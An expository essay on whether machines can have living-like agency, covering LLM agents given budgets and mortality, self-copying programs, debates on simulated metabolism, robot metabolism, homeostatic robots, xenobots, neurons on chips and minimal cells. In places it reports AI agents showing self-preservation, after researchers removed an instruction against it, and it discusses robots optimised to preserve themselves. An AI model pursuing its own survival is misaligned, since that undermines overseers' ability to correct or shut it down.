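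At first, one agent woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. After the experimenters lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its description to greet "the next self who wakes up". It later compiled its essays into a book, and around the 85th day a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first income any of the agents had earned independently.

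That was far too little to keep an agent running. The agents had started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to support itself, so from 9 May the experimenters paid a basic income of $15 a day. The book sale brought in as much as eight hours of that income. People also opened the agents' accounts, fixed faults and added new software.

The agents' apparent interest in survival is hard to interpret. The platform's standard instructions had told them not to pursue self-preservation, but Masumori and colleagues removed this instruction and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Unprompted messages then increased steeply, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate emergent behaviour from the effect of the new instructions. They claim neither closure nor autopoiesis. They also observed that a model that solves assigned problems competently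 is much weaker at identifying which problems to solve to keep itself running. This weakness looks like a limitation of particular models and software rather than of computers.

The agent in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* faces a final death within its simulation. It starts with 350 points of health, and the number can only fall. In each encounter a scripted partner makes a request, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can refuse silently, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and propose an exchange. Answering costs health, but a partner who responds well protects the agent from the wear of that round. Apart from a small random variation, each event reduces health h by

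damage = b × (2 − h/350)

where b is the basic severity of the event. The same event therefore does almost twice as much damage near death as at full health. The agent learns from up to 60 encounters which approach works with which partner and style of request. It then favours whatever action should leave it with the longest remaining life.

To test what mortality adds, the experimenters copied each of 400 trained agents into three conditions. In the mortal condition, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, the software restored the agent's health after every round, and in the third, health never changed. The agents kept what they had learned about language in all three, and the right expression raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points. But a good choice left the agent in better health for the next round only in the mortal condition. Mortal agents that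 used what they had learned about particular partners and styles survived about one round longer, out of a possible 40, than those that used only averages.

Much of this result follows from the set-up. If the software restores an agent's health, no difference in health can carry over to the next round. The agents in the other two conditions also pursued an external score instead of remaining life, so their health had no reason to influence their choices. The experiment defines precariousness precisely enough to program, but it is weak evidence about what precariousness does. The paper treats self-production as a different and stronger goal.

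The table shows how much the experimenters provide in each case. All five systems also depend on a computer and electricity that they did nothing to produce.

| System | What lasts | What keeps it going | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's automaton | A machine pattern and its description | Construction and copying by the machine | The grid, its rule and the first machine |
| Program soup | A short copying program | Copying itself over other programs | The interpreter, the memory and the random pairing |
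| Hintze's models | A genome, over many generations | Each model's training and recitation | The first genome, the box and the computing budget |
| OpenLife agents | A memory, a self-description and access to a language model | The agent's own rewriting, background programs and human help | Money, accounts, repairs and the underlying model |
| The mortal language agent | A falling health value and a record of encounters | Protection that the agent wins from its partners | The partners, the rules of the body and the aim of living longer |

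### Simulation and realisation

Many critics think no improvement in such programs would matter, because a simulated metabolism does not metabolise anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Artificial Life*, writes that virtual living systems are "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot". He accepts that a synthetic system made of unusual materials could be alive if it had the right causal connections with the real world.

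In a paper for the first workshop on artificial life, in 1987, Pattee distinguished simulations from realisations. As the online entry *simulation* explains, a simulation maps the observable features of a system onto symbols, while a realisation is a functional replacement, which we judge by how well it works. A dialysis machine looks nothing like a kidney but removes waste from the blood, whereas a computer model could represent every cell of a kidney and remove none. Making the model more accurate would improve its predictions without bringing it any closer to cleaning blood. Pattee later placed many well-known programs of the kind this section covers, including Fontana's functions that produce one another, in a school that models life while disregarding elementary physical laws.

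In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the philosopher Margaret Boden asks what such programs lack and separates three senses of "metabolism".

In the weakest sense, a system metabolises if it needs energy to exist. Programs do, since they stop when the power is cut. In a stronger sense, a system metabolises only if it has its own limited supply of energy, which it uses up by acting. Grey Walter's battery-powered robots met this condition, but a simulated animal whose "energy" is a number in memory does not.

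Biologists use "metabolism" in a still stronger sense. An organism uses energy and matter to build and maintain its body, as well as to power its behaviour. It converts energy from outside into a few energy-carrying chemicals, stores some for later and releases it when needed. Boden argues that no purely virtual creature can metabolise in this sense, and that the robots of the time did not either. The animals in the 1996 computer game *Creatures* had 255 simulated chemicals, with reactions that imitated digestion, hormones and immunity, but the game contained no actual glucose.

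Milan Zeleny's 1977 computer model is a harder case. In it, catalysts turn simulated molecules into links, which join into a membrane. The membrane traps the catalysts, which go on making links, and new links can close a gap when an old one breaks up. Boden accepts that this is autopoietic. Yet neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela considered it alive, because the self-production does not happen in physical space.

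### When the simulated activity is the real thing

Defenders of digital life reply that programs are physical too. Boden reports that Langton and the ecologist Tom Ray stressed that computers are material and need energy. In the early 1990s Ray created Tierra, a virtual world in which self-copying programs compete for space in a computer's memory. The computer's chips limit that space, so a species with shorter programs can fit more individuals into it. When a program in Tierra or the later soup copies itself, it changes the electrical state of real memory cells, so the copying is real rather than simulated.

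This reply shows that programs exist physically, which the critics can accept. The important question is which activities a program can actually perform and which it can only simulate. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, because addition consists of relations between numbers and anything that produces the right relations is adding. A program that simulates a chess player also really plays chess. But a simulated storm produces no rain, because rain consists of falling water.

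A program can really copy a text, just as it can really add numbers, but it can only simulate metabolism in the biologists' sense, just as it can only simulate rain. Whether it can really maintain itself depends on what is being maintained. A program can maintain a pattern, such as a genome or a set of memories, by rewriting symbols. That is not enough to maintain a body, so the program would also have to control machinery that repairs the body.

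The distinction also separates the mortal language agent from the OpenLife agents and Hintze's models. The mortal agent's health is a simulated number, since nothing in the computer deteriorates as it falls. The OpenLife agents have a budget of real money that pays for their computation, and Hintze's models use up a real allowance of processor work. Both come closer to Boden's intermediate sense of metabolism than the programs she discussed, although an allowance only permits the use of electricity and does not store energy as a charged battery does.

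### Which kinds of agency the programs have

Both the OpenLife agents and the mortal language agent are clearly agents in the thin sense used in AI, because they select actions towards an objective. Only one of the two has a simulated body, but this sense does not require one. The replicators in the soup barely qualify, since they copy themselves the same way whatever is next to them.

Hintze uses a Darwinian definition of life, which applies to populations that reproduce with inherited variation. This definition does not settle whether something is an agent. A virus particle meets it as part of such a population, yet does nothing to maintain itself outside a host.

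The strict definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues is the most interesting test, because any self-sustaining network that adjusts how it interacts with its environment to keep itself going can meet it, whatever it is made of. If a pattern in a running program can be such a network, the simulation objection does not rule it out. The strings in Clark and colleagues' Stringmol produce one another but have very little flexible behaviour. The OpenLife agents behave much more flexibly and rewrite the files that shape their next waking, but most of what sustains them does not depend on them. A program that behaved flexibly and also produced its own parts would have a good claim to agency in this sense. It could run on an ordinary computer, so by this definition the obstacle is engineering.

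Anyone who thinks an agent's goals must come from maintaining a physical body will reject that claim. By this standard none of the five systems is an agent, and a larger soup or a longer experiment wouldn't make it one. Boden also argues that a living body needs a network of interlocking biochemical processes, because an organism has to make its own molecules and store energy. But those reasons support a more general requirement, that a system produce its own materials and manage its own energy. A robot factory that made and repaired all its own parts would do the first and could do the second. Boden does allow for unfamiliar biochemistry, which might not be based on carbon.

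## Machines built from other materials

Engineers can also build machines out of magnets, ionised gas or living cells. If the architecture of conventional computers is the obstacle to living-like agency, some of these machines should be able to avoid it. Some biologists doubt this, because they think agency depends on what organisms are made of and where they came from.

### Does agency depend on proteins and ancestors?

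Hammers made from different materials can all drive in a nail. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that, unlike a hammer's function, what an organism does is inseparable from its materials, such as DNA, proteins and membranes. They call this the "radical materiality" of life and infer that agency is inseparable from the same materials.

Their second argument is about history. Unlike a flame, which appears whenever the conditions are right, an organism comes only from another organism. Its ancestors also changed what was possible for other organisms. For example, no bacterium could live in a swim bladder before fish evolved them. A physicist can specify in advance all the positions and momenta that a set of planets might have, but no equivalent list of possibilities exists for living things.

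On this view, only cells, alone or in larger organisms, have minimal agency. Viruses lack it because they can do nothing without a host. Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that machines are unlikely to develop agency, without ruling it out, and that any agency machines seem to have belongs to their makers.

The argument from materials relies on the fact that every known agent is made of cells. But all known cells descend from a common ancestor, so they may share their materials because they inherited them, not because agency needs them. Cells also tolerate some substitutions. In 2011 Philippe Marlière and colleagues reported that they had bred *E. coli* that could grow with the synthetic compound chlorouracil replacing nearly all the thymine, one of the four standard bases, in their DNA. Chlorouracil is chemically very similar to thymine, however, so the experiment does not show that an agent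 could be made of silicon.

The argument from history has the same problem as other appeals to origins, because a bacterium assembled by chemists would need food as much as any other bacterium. Soto and Sonnenschein give a better reason for doubt when they point out that AI systems cannot maintain themselves or make their own hardware, but that is a fact about how people build these systems now.

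### Is the idea of a machine out of date?

The roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin agree that life is more than the sum of its molecules, but they reject the contrast between living things and machines. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), they define a machine as a device built on rational principles that let people predict its behaviour to some degree. They argue that many of the supposed differences are out of date. Learning algorithms use chance, and robots often carry out a task in ways their builders did not expect. Evolutionary algorithms have produced robots and jet engines that nobody designed in detail.

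They also point to machines that make machines, including printers they say print and assemble almost all of their own parts. This example is weaker than they suggest. The best-known such printer, RepRap, prints many of its own plastic parts, but people buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer.

Bongard and Levin accept one real difference between organisms and machines, at least for now. An organism's parts pursue their own goals at many levels. In a developing tadpole, for example, the organs of the face move into the arrangement of a frog's face even if they start in the wrong places. A robot's parts normally have no such goals. This makes the robot less adaptable, but it also means that a part rarely turns against the whole, as a cancer cell does. Bongard and Levin see no deep reason why engineers could not build machines from parts that pursue their own goals.

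In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin argues that calling something a machine or an agent means proposing a way of dealing with it. We rewire a clock, reset a thermostat, train a dog and reason with a person. Experiments show which methods work on a given system, so agency is a matter of degree. Levin asks whether a cyborg made of half human cells and half circuits would count as a machine or an agent.

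On the strict view of agency, the answer to that question depends on which of its own parts the cyborg produces and maintains. The answer may also come in degrees, but it does not depend on how anyone deals with the cyborg. Levin's experiments test whether it is useful to treat a system as having goals, which is closer to the thin sense of agency. A chess program would do well on such a test, although nothing that happens in a game affects whether the program continues to exist.

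The two views differ more in tone than in substance. Levin largely agrees that the machines made so far are unlike life, and says most of them do not use life's architecture. He expects this claim to have "a very short shelf-life" because he thinks engineers can extend that architecture to new materials.

### Dust in an ionised gas

A dusty plasma is a gas in which many atoms have lost electrons, with tiny solid grains floating in it. It has no cells and runs no program. The grains become electrically charged and repel one another, but ions flowing steadily around them can make them attract one another at certain distances, so they settle into lattices or strings. On the International Space Station, where gravity does not pull the dust down, researchers have watched such strings rearrange as conditions change.

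In *Life as Plasmas*, Nicolás Hinrichs and colleagues argue that dusty plasmas have a simple form of closure of constraints, in which the dust channels the flow of ions and the flow holds the dust together. Without power, the structure falls apart at once, so nobody can pause it. Their main example, a helix of dust, comes from a 2007 paper that relied heavily on computer simulation.

Hinrichs and colleagues do not claim that plasmas are alive. They propose five conditions that a system must meet before it makes sense to ask whether it is alive or conscious:

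- Energy throughput: usable energy flows in at or above some minimum rate.
- Entropy production: the system constantly releases disorder, usually as heat, into its surroundings.
- Organisational closure: the system's own past predicts its future much better than its surroundings do.
- Information maintenance: the system stays more orderly with the energy supply on than with it off.
- Regulated sensitivity to noise: random disturbances affect the system's organisation, but only within limits.

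They define the closure score as

[I(inside now; inside later) / (I(outside now; inside later) + ε)] × (1 − e^(−I(inside now; outside now)/ε))

I is again mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, and ε is a small positive number. The first factor is large when the inside predicts itself well and the outside predicts it badly. The second factor is close to zero for an isolated object, so a rock sealed in a box does not score highly just by staying the same.

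This score measures prediction, which Hinrichs and colleagues acknowledge is different from self-production. A wall clock could score well without making any of its parts, because the present position of its hands predicts their next position far better than the room's temperature does, even if the temperature slightly affects the clock's speed.

The other conditions do not exclude computers as clearly as Hinrichs and colleagues suggest. A working chip takes in electricity and gives off heat. A hard disk does not meet the condition of information maintenance because it keeps its data without power, but a server's main memory seems to, because it loses its data unless a circuit keeps rewriting it.

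For comparison, Hinrichs and colleagues ran a soup of self-copying programs like the one Agüera y Arcas and colleagues created. They looked for heredity by calculating how much better the soup compresses than it would based on the frequencies of its individual bytes alone. If compression based on those frequencies takes 6 bits per byte, but a program that also exploits repeated passages takes only 2, the score is 4. The score stayed near zero in soups without replicators and rose to a lasting plateau when replicators took over.

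Hinrichs and colleagues assigned the soup a score of zero for physical closure rather than measuring it, reasoning that ordinary hardware does not need a constant flow of energy to hold its state. They conclude that the soup has heredity but is not physically autonomous, and that the plasma is autonomous but lacks heredity because it contains no sequence to copy.

Three of the measures were tested on mathematical models of two other systems, with predictions registered in advance. One system was a convection pattern, which forms when external heat drives a fluid, and the other was a chemical pattern of spots that maintain themselves and divide.

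| Measure | Convection pattern | Self-maintaining spots |
|---|---|---|
| Information maintenance | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Closure (share of prediction due to the system's own past) | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Sensitivity to noise | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The first and third measures differed between the systems in the opposite direction to the prediction, and closure barely differed. Hinrichs and colleagues attribute this to the quantity they tracked, how unevenly each pattern was spread out, which mostly reflects how active a pattern is. They therefore do not claim to have measured a difference in closure, and they report no closure score for a plasma.

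Laboratory plasmas also depend on a radio-frequency voltage and a gas flow from outside. Bacteria need outside energy too, but they can swim towards it, while the dust in the plasma cannot affect the generator. Hinrichs and colleagues count the plasma's changes of structure as recursive self-maintenance, Bickhard's term for switching activities to stay in existence, but they do not show that a change of structure ever secures more power. The plasma is good evidence that precariousness does not require biochemistry, but much weaker evidence of agency.

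### Robots that take in parts

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University built robots that grow by attaching parts they find or take from other robots (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). The basic part is a 280-gram bar called a Truss Link, which can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres. Magnets at its ends let it join other bars at almost any angle. To count as robot metabolism, the growth must use only the robot's own abilities or help from robots of the same kind, and people may supply only energy and more of the same parts.

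In the main experiment, seven links formed a walking robot in stages.

1. Three links joined into a triangle and three others into a star.
2. The triangle and the star combined into a flat shape with a tail.
3. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
4. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope.

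The robot could also replace its walking stick. A link lets go of its neighbours when its battery runs low, which Wyder and colleagues compare to programmed cell death. In their test, the robot attached to a fresh link, dropped the dead one, toppled twice to get into position and picked up the replacement after about three minutes.

A person at a keyboard controlled the robots in all the physical experiments, either directly or by starting prepared sequences of movements. Folding the tetrahedron was still hard. The team adjusted the track over 37 attempts, and the operator succeeded on the sixth try after the last change. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands and starting positions that favoured the flat shape with a tail, the links formed that shape 44.3% of the time but never formed a tetrahedron.

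People also make the links, from more than $200 of materials each. A cell takes in amino acids and builds them into the machinery that will handle the next amino acids, whereas no arrangement of Truss Links can make a motor or a magnet. The robots can, however, help arrange existing links into new robots. A tetrahedron with a walking stick can reach down through a slot and lift flat links so that they close into a new tetrahedron, which could then find its own stick and do the same. After the last change to this set-up, the method worked in three of ten attempts.

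### Robots with needs

A robot that repairs itself also needs a way to tell when repair is urgent. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) note that intelligence is commonly defined as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. They propose giving machines the overall goal of preserving themselves through homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions within a safe range. They favour soft materials because engineers can now make artificial skins that detect damage. They think such a machine might develop an equivalent of feelings, which would indicate how well it was doing.

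The idea is older than soft robotics. In the late 1940s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a set of four connected electrical units. When a needle moved out of its permitted range, the machine changed some of its own settings at random until all the needles were stable again.

Roboticists now often write needs into a learning algorithm. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, calculate reward as

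reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

Drive measures how far the body is from its preferred state, and β sets the scale of the reward. In the simplest simulation, an agent's energy is either high or low (hungry). Drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so eating when hungry earns a reward of 2.95β. One agent has all the food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to a partner. Passing food gives it a 10% chance of becoming hungry.

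An agent with only its own drive rarely passed food, even when it could see that its partner was hungry. Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. Feeding a hungry partner now brought a reward of about 1.47β, compared with an expected loss of 0.29β from the risk of hunger, and the agent learned to share. The experimenters wrote the formula that produced both the needs and the sympathy, and different numbers in it would have made the agent seek hunger.

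Some physical robots also have only simulated needs. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* describes Mini, a social robot with programmed hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue. Mini chose activities to raise its "well-being" score, which rose from 50 to around 90 out of 100 over 300 time steps. The score could not reach 100 because Mini's other needs grew while it dealt with one. Mini does not eat or drink, so its hunger is simulated, like the health of a mortal language agent.

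Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, criticise earlier work for labelling arbitrary values "homeostatic", and try to give a program a need that affects how it works. Their neural network classifies images of handwritten digits. Every 100 images or so, it can "ingest" or reject a digit. Ingesting a digit it classifies as 5 to 9 raises its learning rate (how much it changes after each image), and ingesting one it classifies as 0 to 4 lowers it. To choose, it tests a simulated copy of itself at each learning rate on recent images and picks the option that gives the more accurate copy.

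The experimenters then kept swapping labels, for instance by calling every 0 a 9. With up to about ten swaps in each pass through the images, the "needful" network did slightly worse than one with a fixed learning rate. With 500 swaps, the needful network kept improving, while the fixed-rate network fell almost to chance.

This network's need is more real than Mini's hunger, because a badly chosen learning rate does make the network learn badly. But the rule that connects digits to the learning rate is arbitrary, and the network stays intact whatever digits it receives. The benefit may also come simply from having an adjustable learning rate. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust the rate, such as the Adam algorithm.

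Keeping its motors from overheating is a physical need for a robot. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) worked with the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot whose motors heat up under load. Carrying 3 kilograms under an ordinary controller, the robot overheated and shut down within about seven minutes. They gave the controller the motor temperatures and trained it with rewards for keeping them within limits, so it could learn to walk in a way that protects the motors.

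*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) extends this idea to energy, joint strain and uncertainty. In this framework, success at a task should never make up for dangerous internal instability, and the robot's internal state affects how much it explores. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* describes a related type of simulated agent that goes straight to food when its energy is low and behaves more variably otherwise.

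Unlike an ordinary language model, these robots have bodies for which things can go well or badly. They still run conventional programs on conventional chips, so their needs don't come from a changed architecture. They protect only parts that people made. Combining them with Columbia's robots would produce a machine that looks for replacement parts when it needs them, but a factory would still have to make those parts.

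### Robots made of frog and human cells

Living cells already make their own parts, and some engineers use them as building material. In 2020 a team that included Bongard and Levin introduced xenobots, clumps of frog cells less than a millimetre wide. An evolutionary algorithm selected simulated bodies that moved well, and a microsurgeon then shaped skin and heart-muscle cells from frog embryos to match. The beating muscle pushed the clump along. Xenobots closed up after the experimenters cut them, and they lived for about ten days on yolk stored in their cells.

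A later version made only of skin cells swam with cilia, tiny beating hairs. In 2021 the team reported that groups of these xenobots, each with about 3,000 cells, pushed loose frog cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop cilia and begin to swim, and some then made piles of their own. This usually stopped after one or two generations, but an algorithm-designed C-shaped body extended it to as many as four. The experimenters supplied fresh loose cells each time, so the process resembles the assembly of Truss Links, except that the new parts were alive and could develop into swimmers on their own once piled together.

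Levin's group then made anthrobots from cells of the adult human windpipe. Each one grows from a single cell, without anyone shaping it, into a ball 30 to 500 micrometres wide and can live for 45 to 60 days. When the researchers placed clusters of anthrobots on a scratch through a layer of human neurons, the neurons grew back across the gap beneath them.

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue that a xenobot's boundary is unclear because the system that explores new designs also includes experimenters, AI tools and laboratory robots. Closure of constraints gives a clearer answer for a finished xenobot. It keeps swimming and healing without the experimenters, so they are part of its history rather than its present organisation.

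It is less clear whether the xenobot as a whole is an agent. Each cell maintains itself, and the clump moves as a result. But the clump has no way to feed, and its swimming does not lead it to anything its cells need. A defender of the strict definition could count the cells as agents and the xenobot as a group of them. Healing is the best evidence that the whole xenobot is an agent, because the cells together restore the body they share.

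### Neurons that play a video game

In 2022 Brett Kagan of the company Cortical Labs and colleagues described DishBrain, a culture of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip with electrodes. They connected the chip to a simplified version of the game *Pong*. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position to the neurons, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal after a hit and an irregular one after a miss. After five minutes, the cultures kept the ball in play for longer, while cultures without this feedback did not improve.

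The set-up combines both kinds of architecture. Researchers can copy the ordinary program that runs the game, but nobody can copy what the neurons have learned into another dish. The neurons make their own proteins, but they die unless people or equipment supply nutrients and warmth and remove waste. The CL1, which Cortical Labs launched in 2025, does this for up to six months.

The game has no effect on any of this, so a neuron that helps to miss the ball receives the same nutrients as before. Kagan and colleagues explain the learning by the free energy principle, which holds that living systems act to make their surroundings more predictable. If they are right, the preference for predictable signals comes from the neurons, and the experimenters used it to give them a task. This resembles using a dog's hunger to train it, except that the culture is fed however it plays.

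### Making a cell from fewer parts, or from none

Synthetic biologists have tried to find out how few genes a cell needs to live. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic genome into a bacterium. They then removed genes, and by 2016 they had a cell with only 473. At the time, they did not know what 149 of these genes did. The cell copied itself about every three hours but produced offspring of odd shapes and sizes. Restoring 19 genes made its division more regular.

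This cell reads its own genome and rebuilds its own machinery, so it has semantic closure and a network of parts that produce one another. It needs a rich broth because it has lost the ability to make many basic molecules. It also cannot swim. In 2022 researchers in Japan added seven genes from another bacterium to a version of the cell, which let it swim, but nothing directed it towards food. Self-production can therefore exist with very little behaviour, and an AI agent can behave in complex ways without producing itself.

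Other groups don't start from a living cell. They mix purified ribosomes with about 36 proteins and other molecules, and the mixture makes proteins when they add DNA. In 2020 a team in Lausanne kept such a mixture running for about a day, during which the mixture replaced several of its own proteins. A device with tiny channels constantly supplied fresh ingredients and removed old ones. The ribosomes still came from bacteria. They are the hardest part to replace because each contains more than 50 proteins and three RNA molecules.

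### Why the closest cases use living cells

The table compares the systems by the features that sceptics consider most important.

| System | Self-production | Software and hardware | Precariousness | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusty plasma | Dust and ion flow sustain a pattern | No software | Falls apart at once without power | None that it acts on |
| Columbia's robots | They arrange ready-made links | Separate | A link with a flat battery drops off but stays intact | The operator's |
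| Robots with needs | None | Separate | Real for motor heat, simulated for hunger | Safe ranges that designers chose |
| Xenobots and anthrobots | The cells maintain themselves | No separate program once built | Die within days or weeks | The cells' own; unclear for the whole |
| Neurons on a chip | The cells maintain themselves | Separate in the computer, not in the neurons | Die without constant care | Perhaps the neurons' own, but the task is the experimenters' |
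| Minimal bacterium | Almost complete, given a rich broth | The genome encodes the machinery that reads it | Dies if it starves | To keep itself going |
| Protein-making mixture | Some of its proteins | As in the bacterium, but incomplete | Runs down without fresh ingredients | None |

The bacterium comes closest to living-like agency, followed by the robots made of cells. The minimal bacterium maintains itself even though people chose its genes, so design is compatible with living-like agency. But in both cases engineers changed the genome or the shape of something that was already producing itself, so neither is evidence that anyone can create self-production where there was none.

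Machines built from living cells are poor evidence that only cells can repair themselves. Evolution has had more than three billion years to improve the chemistry of cells, so engineers who need self-repair naturally use a material that already has it. Machines made of plastic and silicon are at an early stage by comparison, and few engineers have tried to make robots that produce their own parts.

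A cell assembled entirely from purified or synthetic molecules would be a better test. If it grew and divided, the claim that agency requires descent from other organisms would be hard to defend. Soto and Sonnenschein could still say that the cell was made of the right materials. Testing that claim would require a self-producing system with a quite different chemistry. Neither experiment would satisfy all of Jaeger's requirements for an algorithm that makes its own hardware, but both would show whether a system can acquire goals of its own without inheriting them.

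### What people would owe such a system

Noble and Noble write that if a machine could reproduce the way organisms harness chance, the distinction between artificial and natural would disappear. They add that this would raise ethical issues about how people treat such machines, but do not say what people would owe them.

One possible answer is that people have duties to anything that can fare well or badly. A machine with living-like agency would qualify by definition, but so would a bacterium, and people kill bacteria without remorse when they boil drinking water. The philosopher Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism has a good of its own and deserves moral consideration, although he allowed people to defend themselves against harmful ones. Many other philosophers, including Peter Singer, think only beings that can feel have interests that count. On that view,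 people would have duties to a machine with living-like agency only if it could also feel.

Man and Damasio connect the two, since they expect regulation of the body to give rise to something like feelings. If they are right, the question could arise for a fairly simple robot with real needs, long before anyone builds a machine that produces all its own parts. But none of the robots described above offers evidence of feelings. A high well-being score for Mini shows only that the program meets its targets.

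What a system is made of seems a poor guide to how to treat it. Levin imagines an eloquent, likeable visitor from space who looks metallic and may have been designed, and asks whether we would judge its moral standing by its composition or origin. Most people would surely want to know what could harm it. Soto and Sonnenschein are more concerned that AI could do harm for which its human designers and users would be wholly responsible. People could still be responsible if the machine had goals of its own, just as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite.

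A machine with its own needs might also compete with people for energy and materials. Man and colleagues acknowledge the risk of optimizing robots for self-preservation and suggest giving them empathy. In simulations by Yoshida and Man, seeing that a partner was hungry was not enough to make an agent help. Noble and Noble think that something that only obeys is a tool, so anyone who builds a true agent will have to accept its unpredictability.

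A machine that had to keep rebuilding itself would begin to fall apart when its power went off, so shutting it down would also be more serious than pausing a program.
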